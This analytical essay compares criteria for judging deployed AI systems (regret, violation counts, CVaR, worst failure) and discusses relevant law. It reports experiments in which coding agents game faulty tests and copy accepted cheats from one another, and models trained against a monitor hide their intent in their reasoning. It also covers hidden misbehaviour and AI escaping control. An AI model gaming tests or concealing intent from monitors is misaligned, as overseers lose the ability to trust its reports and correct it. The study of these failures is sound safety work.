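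A neural network's loss isn't convex, so training may settle on a model that small adjustments can't improve even though a better one exists. Christiano responds with a heuristic argument that this handicaps aligned and misaligned models alike, and that the fair comparator is the best model training can find. One reader objected that the comparator should be whatever people would use instead of the system. That might be human workers, who could outperform every model training can find.

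The argument also depends on a reward that reflects the real value of each decision, and nobody can compute that value exactly because some consequences take years to appear. Low stakes do remove the need to prepare for unfamiliar situations. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but it keeps learning from the cases that come up, and by assumption its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

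### Small errors and gamed rewards

Regret is the right score for frequent small errors, such as a useless code suggestion or a badly timed reminder, which fit the low-stakes setting well. These errors are common enough to measure, they can fairly be added up, and the learner has to make some of them to improve. An operator would learn almost nothing about such a system from a limit on its worst single failure. If each user has a separate learner, the operator should also ask for a bound on the tail of the regret distribution, because a few users could otherwise be stuck with the worse option for years.

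Regret fails when the reward is wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. In its experiments, AI agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

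Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. An agent that cheats on 7% of 1,000 problems earns 70, while an honest comparator that never passes every test earns 0, so the agent's regret is −70. If training raises its cheating rate to 94%, its regret falls to −940, and faster retraining on this reward would only help it learn to cheat sooner. If the reward were instead 1 for honest work and 0 for cheating, the agent's regret would be 70 before that training and 940 after it.

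Regret is still useful here if the operator computes it from a reward that the learner can't game, such as a careful human review of a random sample. Because failures are frequent, a small sample is enough. If reviewers check 1,000 random tasks out of a million and find 70 cheats, they can estimate the total at 70,000, with a standard error of about 8,000. The operator still has to feed those findings back into training, or the learner will keep optimizing the faulty score.

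### Breaches, accidents and acts that nobody can undo

When a hospital's assistant discloses one patient's record, keeping a thousand other records confidential doesn't make up for it. The same goes for an agent that opens a payroll file without authorization. Firm rules like these should be judged by the strong form of cumulative violation, computed from what actually happened. A budget of 0.002 expected breaches per conversation would let a policy disclose a record in one conversation out of 1,000 indefinitely.

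The simplest version gives every breach a score of 1 and sets the tolerance to zero, so the strong violation is the number of breaches. The zero tolerance also avoids the problem of harm that stays just below a limit. The score has to reflect conduct, not damage, because opening the payroll file is a breach even if the agent closes it and nobody loses anything. An operator should count affected people separately, because one conversation that exposes a million records is a single breach but harms far more people than a hundred conversations that expose one record each.

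A count treats all breaches alike, so it's a poor measure of rare severe accidents. CVaR is better suited to them, provided people are willing to accept some rate of accidents, as they do in traffic, and the operator chooses α to match that rate. At α = 1%, a harm of 60 that occurs once in 100,000 episodes adds only 0.06 to the score.

With α matched to so rare an accident, getting the error in the score down to about 20% would take 2.5 million episodes. The worst single failure can't replace CVaR for ranking such systems, because it depends so much on how long each has run. But it does show engineers which case to study first.

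A system that took control of the resources people need to stop it, or gave decisive help to a mass-casualty attack, could destroy most of what is at stake in one decision. ρ is then close to 1, and the low-stakes bound guarantees nothing. The right criterion for these threats is the probability that the system ever causes such an event over its whole deployment, which is why Plaut and colleagues ask for subconstant regret.

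Suppose a government accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an event over a billion conversations. If the risk is the same in each conversation, it can be at most 10⁻¹³ per conversation. By the rule of three, showing this would take 30 trillion conversations without such an event, or 30,000 times the whole deployment. The risk also won't be the same in each conversation, because an attacker who finds a request that works will use it again and may share it.

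A clean log is even weaker evidence that a permanent loss of control is unlikely. People can read the log and act on it only if the loss hasn't happened, so they would find a clean log whether the risk was large or small.

The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the record, and considering the worst conceivable harm helps. A model without access to its own weights, or to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, can't use them to cause a disaster, whatever its tendencies. An operator who can block such access has less need to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹³.

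### Losses too gradual for any limit

People can also lose control without any such event. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in tiny pieces, spread over thousands of days. Each decision there is low-stakes, but AI could still cause enormous trouble if people couldn't understand what the pieces added up to.

Suppose each episode removes a millionth of the remaining share of important decisions that people can still understand and reverse. After a million episodes, 37% of the original share is left. With a tolerance of 0.001 per episode, there have been no violations, weak or strong. The worst single failure is a loss of one millionth, and CVaR is no higher at any α.

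Regret is the only one of the four criteria that adds up these losses, and it does so only if the reward includes human influence. Total regret then comes to 63% of the influence people started with, but the average per episode is below a millionth, so an operator who reports averages will miss the loss. If the reward is user satisfaction, regret may be zero or negative throughout, because people are often pleased to hand over a tedious decision.

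A better approach is to set a minimum level of influence instead of limiting how much it changes. If people must keep at least 90% of the influence they started with, the system in the example breaks the limit after about 105,000 episodes. Erosion then counts as a violation, and somebody can act on it while most of the influence remains.

There is no agreed measure of human influence. An organization might track how many of its decisions a person really reviewed, or how long it could keep working without the system, but both are rough substitutes. A system may also gradually change what its users want. Their ratings would then stay high, so the measure has to rest on standards that people set before deployment.

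### Misbehavior that stays out of the record

If a system can keep its misbehavior out of the record, switching criteria doesn't help. How much a clean record should reassure an overseer depends on how likely hidden misbehavior was to be detected. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is hiding misbehavior, and that if it is, it would be caught about once in 10 million episodes. After a million clean episodes, the probability has fallen only to 9.1%. If the detection rate is instead once in 100,000 episodes, the same record lowers the probability to about 1 in 200,000. The overseer can't tell from the record which rate is right, and a system that can recognize tests makes it harder to find out.

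Training on the recorded score can make it less reliable. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and co-authors in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent. The monitor detected fewer violations because it missed more of them. It seems wise to keep at least one check out of training, so that the learner never gets a reward for passing it.

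Hidden misbehavior should be judged by the criterion that fits the harm it could do. Hidden shortcuts in routine code are still small and frequent, and an audit of random samples can estimate how common they are. Hidden preparations to escape human control should be judged like irreversible acts, by their total probability. Concealment changes the evidence available, so an overseer has to rely more on limits to the system's access and on records that the system can't alter, such as a bank's own list of transfers.

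### One mistake in many copies

Counting each episode separately, as we have so far, is a mistake when many copies of a system share a model, instructions or a record of past work, because the copies can then fail together.

Vaid studied this directly in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. In one of them, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the agents cheated because the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

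Suppose each agent in a team of four has a 4% chance of cheating on a task. If the agents act independently, all four cheat about once in 390,000 tasks. But the chance that at least one starts cheating is 15%, and if each of the other three sees that cheat accepted and has a 94% chance of following, all four cheat in about one task out of eight. Anyone who relies on several agents to check one another should assume the second figure until tests show otherwise.

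The 94% figure comes from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and models differed widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiments don't show how often such a chain would start in ordinary work.

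In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code carried a label. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so an operator who tested only that problem would not have learned that cheating could spread.

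Statisticians have a standard correction for results that move together. If every pair among N agents has correlation r, an average over them is only as informative as one over

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent agents. With 256 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is fewer than ten. The correction shows how little a large test can prove, but it doesn't say what the worst case looks like. For that, the operator has to add up the harm across all copies with a common cause and treat the total as one failure.

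The four criteria then apply to causes instead of episodes. The worst single failure becomes the worst version of the model, and CVaR becomes the average over the worst share of versions. In the low-stakes bound, ρk roughly measures how much harm a bad version can do before anybody corrects it. Running many copies makes k large. Cursor Tab handles tens of millions of requests per version, so the bound would start to improve on simple multiplication only after thousands of years. A better reason to regard Cursor Tab as low-stakes is that ρ is tiny, because even its worst possible suggestion does a programmer little harm.

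Retraining speed isn't the only thing that determines k, though. Vaid's agents all had fixed weights, and cheating spread through what they read. Changing what they read only partly stopped it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheats still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents did more, and in the networks they held cheating to 12% instead of 30%. An operator should therefore count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because blocked attempts can spread too.

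### What the law counts

Legislators have also had to choose units and thresholds. California's *SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most heavily trained models, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of one event. Under this definition, the model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". It must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

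This is the worst-single-failure criterion with a threshold. An incident that seriously injures 51 people exceeds the threshold, while 5,000 separate incidents that each kill one person do not. The number is a policy choice, and an earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The threshold applies to the size of the harm and not to its probability, for which the act requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

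The definitions don't specify when several injuries count as one incident. Suppose a faulty update leads a model to attack the computers of 60 hospitals over three days, and one person dies at each hospital. The harm is above the threshold if the update counts as the incident, but far below it if each attack counts separately. Counting by common cause would be more sensible, as it is for other failures that many copies of a model share.

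The act requires developers to report some incidents that fall short of its definition of catastrophe. A developer must report a loss of control that injures even one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception rule applies even if no one has been hurt, which is sensible because waiting for concealed misbehavior to cause harm could leave too little time to respond.

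The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and list of incidents but sets a shorter deadline for reports. It also excludes a fall in share value from property damage. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

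The EU's AI Act starts from much smaller harms. Under *Article 3*, one death is a serious incident, and so is serious harm to one person's health or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Good performance elsewhere does not cancel such an incident, so the rule works like a strong violation with a very low tolerance. *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, has similar ones.

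| Rule | Least harm that can require a report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, for certain kinds of deception; otherwise one injury | 15 days | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Article 73 | One death, one case of serious harm or one infringement of rights obligations | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
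| Code of Practice | The same, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |

The "widespread infringement" in Article 73 comes closest to a rule about accumulated harm. It covers, among other things, unlawful practices by one operator that harm people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time, even if no single victim suffers serious harm. But the practices must breach EU law, so a slow loss of human influence through lawful products would not qualify.

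The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also lets developers report several similar incidents together and asks them to include patterns, such as combined data on near misses. This helps an authority notice a common cause. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of episodes, because ten near misses in a thousand episodes are far more worrying than ten in a billion.

### Catastrophe first or everyday harm first

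These laws reflect an old disagreement about whether catastrophic risks should take priority over more immediate ones. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts the catastrophic risks the act covers with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

The case for putting catastrophe first is that nobody can repair the damage from an attack that kills thousands or a permanent loss of control. A company that treats applicants unfairly can stop, pay compensation and retrain its model, and frequent harms leave evidence that victims and courts can use to force it to. Existing law also covers much everyday harm, but no ordinary lawsuit could deal with an event that left the courts unable to function.

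People who put everyday harm first reply that this harm is happening now and that its victims often get no redress. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased model may never find out why. Small harms also add up. If a system wastes an hour a year for each of a billion users, the yearly loss is more than a thousand lifetimes. They add that estimates of catastrophic risk rest on so little data that people can use them to justify almost any priority.

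This last objection is strong against anyone who settles the matter by expected harm. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as 10 million ordinary injuries. At a probability of 1 in 10 per year, its expected harm equals a million injuries a year, and at 1 in a million, it equals ten. Experts could disagree by that much with no deployment record to check their estimates against. But the objection doesn't show that the risk is low. A wide range of estimates that includes 1 in 10 is a reason for precautions, particularly ones that cost little.

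The two sides conflict less than the argument suggests, because many measures against one kind of harm don't interfere with measures against the other. Requiring a developer to report deception doesn't stop anyone from auditing a hiring tool. The two sides do compete for the attention of regulators and safety staff, and they sometimes conflict over a single safeguard. Suppose a filter against help with biological weapons wrongly blocks 1% of 10 million harmless questions a year. Then 100,000 harmless questions go unanswered, some of them from people with medical problems, in return for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure well.

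The order of priorities also matters less if everyday failures are early signs of worse ones. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. So tolerating a small breach can lead to more of them, at least within one conversation, but the experiments give no evidence that it leads to catastrophe.

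### Combining criteria

Since a single system can pose several of these threats, an operator usually needs more than one criterion and a rule for combining them. Consider four candidate systems for the same deployment of a million conversations:

| Candidate | Chance of irreparable harm | Breaches of firm rules | CVaR, worst 0.1% | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 1,000 |
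| X | 1 in 100,000 | 400 | 8 | 9,000 |
| Y | 1 in 200,000 | 20 | 9 | 30,000 |
| Z | 1 in 210,000 | 20 | 9 | 200,000 |

The most obvious rule is a weighted sum. If each breach and each unit of CVaR counts the same as one unit of regret, W ranks first unless irreparable harm counts for more than about 8.5 million units. With this rule, somebody has to state the weight openly, which is a merit. But few people could defend any particular value, and a small change in the weight can change which system ranks first.

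A strict ranking avoids weights. It compares the chance of irreparable harm first and uses the next column only to break a tie. This puts Z ahead of Y, because 1 in 210,000 is lower than 1 in 200,000. No test could detect so small a difference, yet it would outweigh 170,000 units of regret. Estimated probabilities almost never tie, so in practice a strict ranking ignores every column except the first.

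Pass marks work better. Suppose the operator requires a chance of irreparable harm below 1 in 50,000, at most 50 breaches and a CVaR of at most 10, then picks the passing system with the lowest regret. W fails the first requirement and X fails the second. Y and Z both pass, and Y is chosen because its regret is much lower. Avoiding catastrophe still takes priority, since no amount of reward can make up for failing a requirement, but differences too small to measure no longer decide which system is chosen.

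A system just inside every pass mark gets no credit for becoming safer, so a learner that optimizes reward will tend to drift toward the limits. Continuing to penalize harm below the limit would counter this. If no candidate passes, the rule implies that nobody should deploy any of them, but an operator who has already spent the money will be tempted to loosen the marks, which is a reason to publish them before testing starts.

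The criteria also differ in who can assess them. A learner can track its own violations, and algorithms for constrained problems can already handle several violation budgets at once. But the learner can't discover the chance of irreparable harm by trial and error, so people have to judge it before deployment from the system's access, its abilities and any tests they trust.

A system that keeps learning has to be judged again whenever an update might have changed the answer. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* similarly requires developers to finish a new assessment before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable. A full assessment can't fit into the five hours between two versions of a coding agent. The developer would instead have to assess the updating process, limit how far one update may move the model, and stop for a full review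 when an update exceeds those limits.
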